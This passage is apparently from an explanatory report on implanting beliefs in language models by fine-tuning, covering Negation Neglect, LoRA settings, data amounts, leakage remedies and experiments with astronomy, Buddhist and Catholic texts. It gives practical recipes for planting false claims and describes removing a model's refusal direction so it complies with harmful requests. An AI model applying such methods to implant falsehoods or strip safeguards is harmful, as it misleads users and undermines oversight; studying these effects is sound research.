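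Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested much heavier warnings and called the result Negation Neglect. They made up six claims, including that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated documents that treated it as true, then added several sentences at the beginning and end saying that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of the language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim and measured belief with 50 questions per claim.

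| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
| Training on documents with warnings and the true version of events | 39.9% |
| Documents with warnings in the context, without training | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered belief by less than four percentage points. Belief stayed about the same when the researchers also put a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. Stating the truth, such as naming the real 100 metres champion, reduced belief more, but it remained fairly common, especially for the more plausible claims. The model mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its context (last row), which shows that it could understand the warnings.

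Denials inside the sentence were far more effective. For two of the claims, the researchers generated new documents that treated the claim as a myth, with wording such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". After training, belief was 0 percent for the Sheeran claim and 7 percent for the claim that Brennan Holloway, an invented man, was a dentist. The model denied the Holloway claim in open answers but still tended to write "dentist" when asked to fill in a gap, because the repeated denials had linked his name with the job. When the researchers left words related to dentistry out of the loss calculation, belief fell to 1.6 percent.

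Labels other than "false" also failed to stop models from believing the claim. The researchers tried four alternatives, including labelling the claim as fiction and giving it a 3 percent chance of being true. In a smaller Qwen model, the average belief rate rose from 12.0 percent to more than 97 percent with every label. They found Negation Neglect in every model they tested, including Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1.

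The loss formula helps explain how this can happen, because a model can predict both the warning and the story without applying one to the other. Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model could instead fit the documents while still disbelieving them. Using the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, they trained a model on documents full of warnings, together with answers to 150 questions. The answers either denied the eruption or did not mention it. The model rejected the claim and predicted unseen documents as well as a model trained without those answers, with a loss of 1.12 in both cases.

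The researchers then removed the answers and continued training on the documents, and the model's belief in the claims rose quickly. Disbelief fitted the texts equally well, but ordinary training moved the model away from it. The researchers describe this as a bias towards representing claims as true, and they do not know where it comes from. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged, so full fine-tuning or pretraining might behave differently.

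*How language models process negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible reason why in-sentence denials work. It found that two models with seven to eight billion weights mainly build a single representation of a negated phrase, so that "not gas" points towards liquids and solids. A "not" next to the claim may become part of what the model learns, while a warning in another sentence may remain separate. This is a guess, because the study examined how models process negation, not how they learn from it.

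### The Harry Potter objection

Readers of Negation Neglect objected that if training ignores labels such as "fiction", models should think that Harry Potter is real, but they don't.

Mayne and colleagues replied that models need not rely on a label in this case, because much other text discusses Harry Potter as a series of books and films. They also recalled an unpublished test in which half the documents supported an invented claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more outlandish claims, belief ended near zero. They accepted that this might not explain every case and suspected post-training also plays a part.

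One member of the team described a contrary result. Kimi K2.5 was trained on documents, without warnings, about an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. In its reasoning, the model often brought up the earthquake and then dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the disaster film *San Andreas*. The researcher suggested, with low confidence, that to dismiss a claim this way, a model needs a familiar fictional setting to place it in. The training may also have been too weak.

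The reply is convincing for famous stories, and it probably applies to famous esoteric traditions too. Pretraining text contains many histories and encyclopaedia articles that describe alchemy as a pre-scientific practice, and a new set of documents would have to outweigh them. A private system invented last year has no such commentary. If its author calls it a work of imagination only in the preface, the preface is the only evidence of its status, and models tend not to pick up that kind of evidence during fine-tuning.

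### Instructions to pretend

Framing a false claim as pretense can stop a model from believing it. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats with a system prompt that gave a false account, labeled it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they tested the model without the system prompt, it did not believe the claim. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary truthful answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document prevented belief less reliably.

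Mayne and colleagues saw something similar in another brief, unpublished experiment. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model only on the reply, which was the usual document. The model's belief in the claim did not increase at all. One likely explanation is that the model could predict the document from the paragraph, so training did little to store the claim in the weights.

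If someone generates training data by telling a chatbot to play a magus and leaves that instruction in the data, the model may learn only to play a magus when told to. Removing the instruction does not fully solve the problem, because how the text was produced can still make a difference. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of producing training text for 12 false versions of recent news. In one, the instructions were to answer as if the false version were true and never admit that it was false. In the other, the instructions described a world where the false version had happened, along with the consequences. The researchers removed the instructions before training.

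Both kinds of training led models to assert the false version, but the models differed on a truth probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether it treats a statement as true. In models trained on the text from a coherent world, the probe usually scored the false version above the true one. In models trained on the text from bare instructions, the true version more often kept the higher score. Those models also gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions for 11 of the 12 facts. These results suggest that an esoteric project would do better with documents from a world where the doctrine is true than with speeches by a character ordered to defend it.

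### Three sentences about Mercury

Suppose someone prepares three sets of documents of the same variety and length. The first repeatedly states that Mercury rules the mind. The second states that alchemists held that Mercury rules the mind. The third states that Mercury does not rule the mind.

The first set resembles the ordinary recipe, but its main obstacle is that the claim conflicts with what the model has already learned about planets. The claim is also vague, which is a disadvantage given the results on direct statement. Documents in which Mercury's position changes how quickly people learn languages would give the model something definite to use.

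The third set should mostly teach the model to deny the claim, as the Ed Sheeran documents did. It might also strengthen the model's association between Mercury and the mind, so that it completes "Mercury rules the ..." with "mind" but rejects the idea when asked. The model probably has this association already, because the tradition is so well known.

The second set is the hardest to predict, and none of these experiments tested its wording. The words "alchemists held that" are inside the sentence, as "not" is in the third set, so the model may learn only a fact about alchemists. But unlike "not", which reverses the claim, "held that" leaves open whether the alchemists were right, so the model has to get that judgement from elsewhere. Pretraining probably supplies it for Mercury, but if the doctrine is unfamiliar, the model might gradually come to believe it after training on thousands of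 attributed statements.

The position of the attribution probably matters more than its exact wording. Scholarly editors often explain in an introduction that the author's astronomy is obsolete, then reproduce two hundred pages of doctrine without comment. This layout is close to the one that failed in the warning experiments. It may be worse, because training software usually cuts long books into pieces, and most of the pieces will not contain the introduction. Someone who wants a model to know the doctrines without believing them would do better to rewrite them one by one, with the attribution and any denial in the same sentence: "Alchemists held that Mercury rules the mind, but it does not."

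A small experiment could check this by training three copies of the same model, one on each set, and then asking each copy what alchemists believed and whether a child's horoscope should affect the choice of school.

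## Running the fine-tuning: how much text, which settings, what gets damaged

Once the documents are ready, the remaining steps are to choose a model, decide how hard to train it, and check what else the training changed. The last step is easy to skip. Training on a narrow set of texts can make a model ramble, repeat itself, invent names, and bring up its new subject in unrelated conversations. If the texts are mystical, users can mistake these faults for inspiration.

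### Training a small part of the model

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes far more memory than running it, because the training software stores several extra numbers for each weight. Most hobbyists and many researchers therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small addition to the weights.

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Slocum and colleagues used for most of their tests, has some matrices with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67.1 million weights each. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices to the original:

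new matrix = *W* + *BA*

Here *W* is the original matrix, *B* has 8,192 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 8,192 columns, where *r* is called the rank. (Most software also multiplies *BA* by a fixed scaling factor.) At rank 16, *B* and *A* contain 131,072 weights each, so training adjusts 262,144 weights, about 0.4 percent of the 67.1 million in *W*. *BA* is the same size as *W*, so every weight in the matrix can change. But the changes aren't independent, and they can shift the matrix's output along only 16 directions, whatever the input.

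Implanting a claim does not seem to require many directions. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. At rank 1, which trains only 16,384 numbers for a matrix of this size, one pass through the documents worked much less well, but ten passes again produced strong belief.

LoRA also makes it easy to check whether training changed a model. The added matrices can stay in a separate file, and leaving that file out restores the original model, so anyone can ask both versions the same questions.

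### Which models a private user can train

Hardware is the main limit when fine-tuning an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) trained models of up to seven billion weights on a single graphics processor.

For larger models, users can rent a training service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker, which uses LoRA. According to Sacra's company profile, *Thinking Machines*, Tinker supports open-weight models such as Qwen3, Llama 3 and Kimi K2, and lets users download what they have trained. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists training at $1.50 per million tokens for Inkling 2 Small, which has 594 billion weights but uses only 17 billion for each token. At that price, a run of 20.5 million tokens would cost about $31.

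OpenAI, meanwhile, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It notified developers on May 7, 2026, and began by blocking new organisations from starting training jobs, the software company Tessl reported. Existing active customers can train until January 6, 2027, according to an email quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's developer forum. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer pointed out that only versions of GPT-4.1 were open to supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers. Customers can keep using their trained models until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

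A new user in December 2026 therefore cannot use this service to train an OpenAI model on the *Corpus Hermeticum*. A newly made occult version of GPT-6 probably consists of custom instructions and uploaded files.

### How much text it takes

Two research teams have described working recipes in detail. Both trained models on synthetic documents about one invented world at a time.

| | Slocum and colleagues | Apollo Research |
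|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b |
| Synthetic documents | 40,000 | About 9,600 |
| Average length | About 500 tokens | About 2,100 tokens |
| Total synthetic text | About 20 million tokens | About 20.5 million tokens |
| Ordinary web text | 40,000 documents | None in some experiments |
| Passes through the text | One | One as standard, three often better |
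| LoRA rank | 64 | 32 |

Twenty million tokens is roughly 15 million words, or 150 books of 100,000 words each. Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, and the model usually began to assert the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. With 10,000 documents, it reliably gave the false answer to direct questions about the more plausible claims. For claims that contradict basic knowledge, the model's belief kept increasing up to 40,000 documents.

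A 100,000-word treatise comes to about 130,000 tokens, far below that range, but generating more text is cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and estimated that GPT-4.1 nano would cost about $16.

Repeating a small collection of documents can partly replace using a large one. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but repeated fewer documents more often, belief in plausible claims held up. Belief in one implausible claim, however, fell from 80 to 50 percent when they used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000. In several Apollo Research experiments, with training fixed at 20.5 million tokens, three passes through a third of the text gave better recall and changed behaviour more than one pass through all of it. A larger variety of documents is probably still better for teaching a model that planets act on metals,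 because that claim is implausible.

Slocum and colleagues tested models with one to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones, so choosing a larger model does not protect against false beliefs.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affects whether a model asserts a claim outside the prompts meant to trigger it. Sutradhar and Roger tried three rates when they trained a model to accept whatever claim stood in a labelled field of its prompt. After 64 steps, all three produced the same belief when the field contained the claim. But the two higher rates, twice and four times the lowest, also made the model assert false claims when the field was missing.

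### Why recipes include ordinary text

A model trained only on documents about one claim tends to bring it up where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false claims, including one that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval. After training on that claim, a model might mention Relyvrio if asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy.

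This follows from the loss formula. If every training document is about Relyvrio, the model lowers its loss by assigning Relyvrio a high probability in every context. If half the documents are ordinary web pages, doing so raises the loss on pages about football or mortgages.

As a second measure, Slocum and colleagues put a short marker at the start of every synthetic document and left it out of the loss calculation, so that the model did not learn to produce it. The model could then learn to expect the claim only after the marker. Together, the two measures greatly reduced stray mentions and did little harm to belief, though the trained models still raised the subject somewhat more often than the original.

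The Apollo Research team's models had the opposite problem and often failed to use what they had learned. The team therefore dropped the marker and, in some experiments, the web text. Putting the actual test questions at the start of the training documents improved recall more than anything else it tried, but some models then wrote like raw web pages and became much worse assistants.

Anyone training a model on esoteric texts faces the same choice of how much ordinary text to mix in. With plenty, the model may mention the doctrine only when asked about it. With none, it may mention Saturn in an answer about plumbing. The second model doesn't necessarily believe the doctrine more, because how often a model mentions a subject is poor evidence that it believes anything about it. Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently learned something false, or in another test something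 true, and asked what it was. The models named the implanted subject about equally often in both tests.

### Wrong answers to familiar questions

Churina and colleagues tested a blunter way to change what a model asserts than implanting a detailed story. Their training text repeated wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. They continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on passages about 52 facts, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "ball" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. The passages came in five styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries.

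They measured each model's preference as

preference = log *p*(right answer) − log *p*(wrong answer)

so a negative number means that the model has switched to the wrong answer. They also recorded what the models actually wrote:

| Passages with the wrong answer | Wrong answers after training |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent, so the models had mostly switched from one answer to another rather than becoming less certain.

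A model would prefer the right answer for a long stretch of training, then switch abruptly to the wrong one. When every passage was wrong, the change became visible after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues equate this with about 100,000 tokens, but at their setting of 1,024 tokens per step it would be about a million, or roughly 20,000 per fact. A hobbyist who tests a model only once, halfway through, could therefore find no effect and give up just before it appears. Saving and testing several versions during training avoids this.

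The models' answers changed most on concrete, common facts and were more stable on specialised or dated ones. This seems to contradict Slocum and colleagues, who found claims against basic knowledge the hardest to implant, but the two experiments measured different things. Replacing "puck" with "ball" changes one word and leaves the rest of physics and sport alone, and Churina and colleagues did not test whether the models would defend the new answer in an argument. A new law of gravity conflicts with almost everything a model has learned about planets. If this explanation is right, training could quite easily make a model name Venus as the alchemists' planet for lead, but making the model reason as though Venus affected lead would be much harder.

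The table also gives a rough idea of what happens when sources disagree. If a tenth of a collection follows one system of correspondences and the rest follows another, the minority system will probably have little effect on the model's answers. If the split is even, the model could answer from one system for some cards or planets and from the other for the rest.

### Run-on text and lower scores

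Some of the damage is obvious. The Apollo Research team found that a trained model would sometimes answer normally and then fail to stop, continuing with random words or text resembling a web page. This happened in 2 to 10 percent of responses from gpt-oss-120b and almost never with Kimi K2.5. The team suspected that training on plain documents had weakened the model's tendency to produce the special token that ends a reply, but adding that token to the end of the documents did not fix the problem.

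Churina and colleagues saw a worse version of this. They gave each model a question with the wrong answer it had learned and asked it to explain the answer. After 100 to 300 training steps, the explanations were fluent but false. One model explained that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons (it has two). After more than 1,000 steps, the models usually kept the wrong answers, but their explanations became incoherent. Asked to justify Marseille as the capital of France, one model produced what read like a tourist's forum post asking for restaurant tips. Others repeated a phrase until they reached the output limit. With occult training texts, the same fault might produce repetition that resembles a chant, and a hopeful user could mistake it for a sign that the model is in a trance.

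Test scores can fall too. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense by asking a model to pick the most likely of four endings to a short scene. A model with three billion weights scored 0.529 before fine-tuning and averaged between 0.367 and 0.408 afterwards, depending on the share of wrong answers in the training data. A seven-billion-weight model fell from 0.579 to between 0.309 and 0.365, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing.

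Churina and colleagues attribute this drop to the false content, but their control experiment casts doubt on that explanation. When they trained the smaller model only on correct answers, its score also fell by 0.15 to 0.17 by the later stages, about as much as with the wrong answers. In that model, at least, the cause was probably long training on a narrow, repetitive set of texts. Training only on accurate documents about the history of alchemy could do similar harm.

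One score went up after the fine-tuning, on a logic test where the model with seven billion weights rose from 0.472 to averages between 0.733 and 0.814. Churina and colleagues suggest that the training reduced interference from the meaning of the words. The result is weak evidence that strange texts improve reasoning, because the smaller model scored 0.860 on the same test before the fine-tuning and got worse afterwards. The larger model may have started low for some trivial reason, such as the way it formatted its answers.

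Fine-tuning does not always reduce a model's abilities. Sutradhar and Roger tested their trained models, including ones trained on 10,000 documents about a single false claim, on general knowledge, graduate-level science and school mathematics. All scored about the same as the original model.

### Invented things taken as real

The same single-claim models had become worse at telling real things from invented ones, which those benchmarks do not measure. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, began the answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They used 24 pairs, each with one real thing and one they had made up, such as the mineral olivine and the non-existent mineral "orrenite". The score, called reality separation, is the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for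 the invented ones, so a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Real things rated real | Invented things rated real | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false claim (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to accept claims from a labelled field | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

The trained models became much more willing to accept things that don't exist, but they did not start to doubt real things. Famous fiction such as Hogwarts was mostly unaffected, with separation falling only from 0.992 to 0.925 in the single-claim models. Sutradhar and Roger did not train a comparison model on confident documents about true claims, so the confident tone, rather than the falsehood, may have caused some of the damage.

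A user can easily run the same test on an occult model by making up a grimoire, an angel or a Renaissance magus and asking the model about it before and after training. If the model describes the made-up grimoire's chapters only after training, it has become more likely to treat invented things as real, and its statements about obscure but real manuscripts also deserve less trust.

Trained models also invent details to support what they have learned. In one example from Sutradhar and Roger, the labelled field contained the claim that the actor Tom Hanks had retired to run a pottery business in Maine. The model added that the studio was named "Hanks Pottery" and was in Waldoboro. Another model, given a made-up economic theorem, added that a 1931 handbook had made it official. None of these details were in the original claims. A model trained on occult texts may be doing the same when it names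 an unknown treatise or a forgotten adept, and this is the most likely source of "new knowledge" that nobody can trace to the training texts.

### Surprising facts that leak

The spread of "vermilion" to skin and sand, after training on a passage that linked the colour with joy, is a different fault from a general readiness to invent. Here one particular word turns up where it doesn't belong. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* measures this by comparing the word's probability before and after training:

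priming = average of *p*(after) / *p*(before)

The average covers a set of unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". A result of 1 means no leakage.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,320 passages, one at a time. The passages ranged from simple true facts to randomly shuffled words, and each contained one of 12 key words. If the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training, the word leaked into answers to other questions. Above that threshold, there was very little leakage. Three exposures to a passage, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough to show the pattern. The leakage mostly stayed within a theme, so a colour word spread to other questions about colour and much less to questions about countries or jobs. Putting the passage in the context instead of training on it had a much weaker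 effect.

Whether a text contradicts what the model knows seems to matter, as well as how surprising it is. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), a model learned a false sentence that placed the arrival of mammals 79 million years ago. It then used 79 for their running speed, the distance they travelled and even their DNA content. Ordinary facts leaked into other answers significantly less, and so did randomly jumbled ones, although those are surprising too. A readable doctrine that conflicts with what the model knows may therefore do more of this damage than a page of nonsense.

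*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* also describes two remedies. The simpler one is to rewrite the text so that it leads up to the surprising word gradually. In the invented system where lead belongs to Venus, the sentence "The metal of Venus is lead" ends on a very unlikely word. A longer version could explain that this system assigns everything soft to Venus, that some metals are soft enough to mark with a fingernail, and that the softest metal in the workshop, lead, therefore belongs to her. The added context makes "lead" much easier to predict. Rewriting the worst passages this way cut leakage by a median of 75 percent in Google's PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in two smaller open-weight models, and the models still learned the original passages.

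The other remedy changes the training. The researchers discarded the largest 8 percent of the changes to the weights. In PaLM 2 this cut leakage by a median of 96 percent, while the model still learned the passage and predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. They do not know why it works. It also requires altering the training software. Anyone preparing esoteric texts can avoid that by checking the probability of each key word in advance and rewriting the sentences where it falls below one in a thousand.

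## Experiments with religious, mystical and pre-scientific texts

Most of the evidence so far comes from invented news, wrong trivia answers and similar material. A few experiments used texts much closer to esoteric writing, including medieval astronomy, Buddhist and Daoist scripture, Catholic teaching and two made-up religions. These experiments are small, and several measure something other than belief, but they come closest to testing how esoteric texts affect a model.

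### What ordinary chatbots answer about astrology and ghosts

Anyone who claims that training made a model believe in astrology needs to know how the model answered beforehand. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline in three small chatbots, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They used a survey from the polling company YouGov that asks whether 13 things, such as ghosts, magic and astrology, are real. Each chatbot answered each question 100 times, with answers scored from 0 ("definitely does not exist") to 3 ("definitely does exist"). The average was 1.20, slightly above "probably does not exist".

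The researchers then altered the chatbots without giving them any new texts. When a safety-trained model processes a harmful request, its activations shift in a consistent direction, and a refusal usually follows. Kim and colleagues located this direction by comparing the average activations for 260 harmful and 260 harmless requests. They then removed it while the model was answering:

new activations = *x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

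Here *x* is the list of activations at one point in the network, *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and *x* · *r* measures how far *x* points in the direction of *r*. The altered chatbots complied with most harmful requests and gave higher ratings to all 13 supernatural items. In a separate test, the researchers left the refusal direction intact and added a direction associated with claiming to be conscious, which raised the ratings further.

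| Item | Ordinary chatbots | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrology | 1.11 | 1.64 | 2.15 |
| Crystal healing | 1.13 | 1.64 | 2.12 |
| Magic | 1.17 | 1.64 | 2.16 |
| Ghosts | 1.23 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| Karma | 1.32 | 1.84 | 2.15 |
| Vampires | 0.84 | 1.53 | 2.12 |
| All 13 items | 1.20 | 1.63 | 2.11 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training, which teaches chatbots not to claim consciousness, also suppresses spiritual belief. A simpler explanation is that the altered chatbots had become more willing to agree with anything. Their belief in vampires rose more than their belief in ghosts, and they also gave higher ratings when asked whether machines such as cars and television sets have minds. However, their ratings for human minds did not change significantly despite having room to rise, which counts against this explanation. Removing one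 direction is also only a rough substitute for undoing safety training. The paper gives the survey's scale as 0 to 3 in some places and 0 to 4 in others, so the finding that belief rose is more reliable than the size of the increase.

The result matters to hobbyists because many of them start from "uncensored" models, which people often make by removing this same direction. Such a model might respond more favorably to astrology even before fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tunes it on a grimoire and then compares it with an ordinary chatbot could wrongly attribute that existing difference to the grimoire. Ordinary chatbots also differ from each other (Llama averaged 1.73 on the survey and the larger Gemma model 0.78), so the only safe comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning.

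The way people ask also matters. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), which studied how models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony, found that the models it tested gave religious beliefs very low credence when asked directly, with no character to play. Kim and colleagues' ordinary chatbots were close to neutral on one question about God. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results don't conflict, but they show that a single question establishes little about a model's starting point.

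### A small model trained on old astronomy

In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained models on astronomy texts written before Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth travels around the Sun. The texts included Ptolemy's *Almagest*, Aristotle's *De Caelo* and a medieval textbook by Johannes de Sacrobosco. Most of them assume a geocentric universe, with the Earth at rest in the centre. Traditional astrology relies on the same picture of the heavens, though these texts are not occult works.

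De Bernardis first trained a very small model, with 110 million weights, from scratch on 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. De Bernardis left out books on science and astronomy and deleted passages about heliocentrism (the view that the Earth and planets circle the Sun) from the rest. De Bernardis then fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 80 percent old astronomy and 20 percent general text.

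The model completed 112 sentence openings, 15 times each, before and after the fine-tuning. Many of the openings used an old-fashioned scholarly style, such as "Concerning the seeming retrogression of the planets, it must be said that ..." Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the completions. "Ambiguous" meant that a completion discussed astronomy without taking a clear position.

| Label | Before the astronomy texts | After |
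|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 41.0% | 54.8% |
| Mentions the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Geocentric | 3.3% | 1.9% |

After training on geocentric books, the model was less likely to make a geocentric claim. It most clearly picked up the books' cautious manner, with the share of completions containing phrases such as "it would seem" or "according to" rising from 11.6 to 20.2 percent. The model was too weak for this to settle much, since about 94 percent of its completions were only partly coherent. But the result does show that a model can absorb the style of a doctrine's defenders without repeating the doctrine more often.

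One completion included the words "the whole earth moves on its axis" in the middle of a muddled passage about the seasons. De Bernardis thinks that such fragments come from recombined patterns in the training text and does not treat them as reasoning, though someone hoping for new insights from old texts might see a rediscovery of Copernicus. The filter may also have missed some modern passages. The version not yet trained on the astronomy texts mentioned the Earth's motion more often, so the phrase can't be credited to those texts.

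### Borrowed doubt and a Buddhist account of AI

A second model trained from scratch also picked up expressions of doubt as a matter of style. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 318 million weights entirely on Classical Chinese, the written language of premodern China. The texts included histories, poems, medical works, Buddhist sutras and Daoist writings.

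This model expressed doubt in 8.3 percent of its answers on familiar subjects but only 3.5 percent on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what a careful person would do. Chen and colleagues explain that Chinese officials often opened with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed, confident answer. The model had learned the formula as part of the genre. They call the difference suggestive because they measured it at seven points in a single training run.

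The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, but its answers did not reflect this difference. Given the false premise that the explorer Zhang Qian had returned from India with the art of flight, it continued, "The Emperor was greatly pleased." Esoteric books have their own stock phrases of modesty and secrecy, so a fine-tuned model that writes that the adepts have veiled the true meaning may simply be reproducing one of them.

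Chen and colleagues also asked the model about things unknown to premodern writers. Its answer on artificial intelligence used the language of Buddhist teaching to describe AI as an ability to know cause and effect, good and evil, and sin and merit. The Chinese term for AI contains the characters for wisdom and ability, which may have prompted this answer. When they asked whether a person could take hold of the sun, the answer described refining *qi*, or vital breath, in terms from Daoist inner alchemy.

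These answers come close to what people hope for from an esoteric model. The model had almost no modern vocabulary, so any question would have produced a premodern answer. It had not learned a scientific account to give instead of the Buddhist one. When a hobbyist fine-tunes a modern model, that model has already learned both accounts, and the training only changes which one is more likely to appear.

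### Frame and stance in a larger model

De Bernardis also ran the larger test on Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model with seven billion weights. Training used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights in compressed form. One copy trained for 500 steps and another for 1,000. Each step used 16 passages of up to 512 tokens, so the longer run covered up to about eight million tokens.

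Qwen's earlier training covered both old and modern astronomy, so De Bernardis had the judge label each completion's frame (such as celestial spheres or orbits) separately from its stance on whether the Earth or the Sun is at the centre. Each version completed the same 112 openings five times, giving 560 completions per version.

| | Original Qwen | After 500 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
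| Premodern frame | 35.2% | 64.5% | 65.4% |
| Geocentric | 8.2% | 14.6% | 15.9% |
| Heliocentric | 21.4% | 5.0% | 2.7% |
| Geocentric, among premodern-frame completions | 24.3% | 22.7% | 23.5% |
| Heliocentric, among premodern-frame completions | 12.7% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the original model's premodern share as 30.9 percent, which makes the increase slightly larger.)

The share of geocentric completions nearly doubled, mainly because the model used a premodern frame more often. Among completions with that frame, the geocentric share stayed at about 23 or 24 percent throughout, so the overall rise may not reflect a change of belief.

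A formula makes the distinction clearer. If *F* is the share of answers with a premodern frame, then

geocentric share = *a* × *F* + *b* × (1 − *F*)

where *a* is the geocentric share among premodern-frame answers and *b* is the geocentric share among all the others. Take some invented numbers. Suppose half of premodern-frame answers are geocentric, along with 5 percent of modern-frame answers. If training raises the premodern share from 20 to 60 percent, the calculation goes as follows:

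- Before: 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.14, or 14 percent
- After: 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.32, or 32 percent

Geocentric answers have more than doubled, although the model is no more likely to give one within either frame. For Qwen, *b* was close to zero, so the geocentric share was roughly *a* × *F*. That gives about 7.5 percent before training (using the 30.9 percent figure) and 15.4 percent after 1,000 steps, close to what De Bernardis observed.

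The same arithmetic applies to an astrology model. The number of answers that say the planets influence people may rise only because more answers are now written in astrological language. To see whether anything else had changed, a user could sort the answers by frame and then compare the stance within each group.

Comparing completions of the same opening by the original model and the model trained for 1,000 steps supports De Bernardis's reading. Of the 560 pairs, 141 changed from a modern to a premodern frame and 9 changed the other way. Only 19 changed from heliocentric to geocentric, and 2 made the opposite change. The pattern held when De Bernardis gave the judge stricter definitions, under which old-fashioned wording alone did not count as a premodern frame. The share of completions with a premodern frame then rose from 23 to 56 percent with training, while the geocentric share of those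 completions was about 32 percent before training and 33 percent after.

The training affected the model's stance as well as its frame. It rarely made the model state the old view, but it made the model much less likely to state the modern one. Within the premodern frame, heliocentric claims fell from 12.7 to 2.2 percent, mostly replaced by ambiguous completions. Fine-tuning on occult texts could similarly produce a model that never endorses astrology but no longer mentions that the evidence is against it.

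The steady figure of 23 or 24 percent also covers different completions before and after training. Roughly half of the premodern-frame completions after training were additional, and in some of those the stance changed along with the frame. De Bernardis suggests that the model settles on a frame first, which limits the stance it then expresses. That may be right, but the percentages show only that frame and stance changed together, not which came first.

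The result is also limited because the openings imitated premodern scholarship, which encourages a premodern reply. De Bernardis did not report asking the trained model in plain modern English whether the Earth goes around the Sun, and no one challenged its geocentric statements or gave it a practical task that depended on them. Use of the premodern frame rose from 38.5 to 90.0 percent for openings phrased as questions about astronomy, but only from 3.6 to 7.1 percent for general openings, so the old style hardly spread beyond its subject.

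The longer Qwen run probably used enough text, because it used more than Slocum and colleagues usually needed before a model began to assert an invented claim. But the documents Slocum and colleagues used all treated one specific claim as true, while the old astronomers wrote mostly about other things, such as calculating planetary positions, and often qualified their statements. This fits the earlier evidence that raw treatises are a poor way to implant a doctrine, although nobody seems to have tried both kinds of text with the same doctrine.

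### From professed faith to refusals

De Bernardis measured what a model writes about a doctrine. A blogger came closer to testing conduct by training models to express religious beliefs and then checking whether they would refuse requests those beliefs forbid. None of the training examples showed the model refusing on religious grounds.

The blogger started from a Mistral model with 12 billion weights that had been through pretraining only, because a finished chatbot already refuses many requests. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on 6,000 questions and answers, in this mixture:

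- 45 percent were ordinary questions on subjects such as mathematics and geography.
- 45 percent were questions answered from a Catholic point of view. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these answers after an instruction to reply as a Catholic. Some reported what the Church teaches, while others simply stated a doctrine as true.
- 10 percent were refusals for reasons unconnected to morality, such as an unclear question or a lack of up-to-date information.

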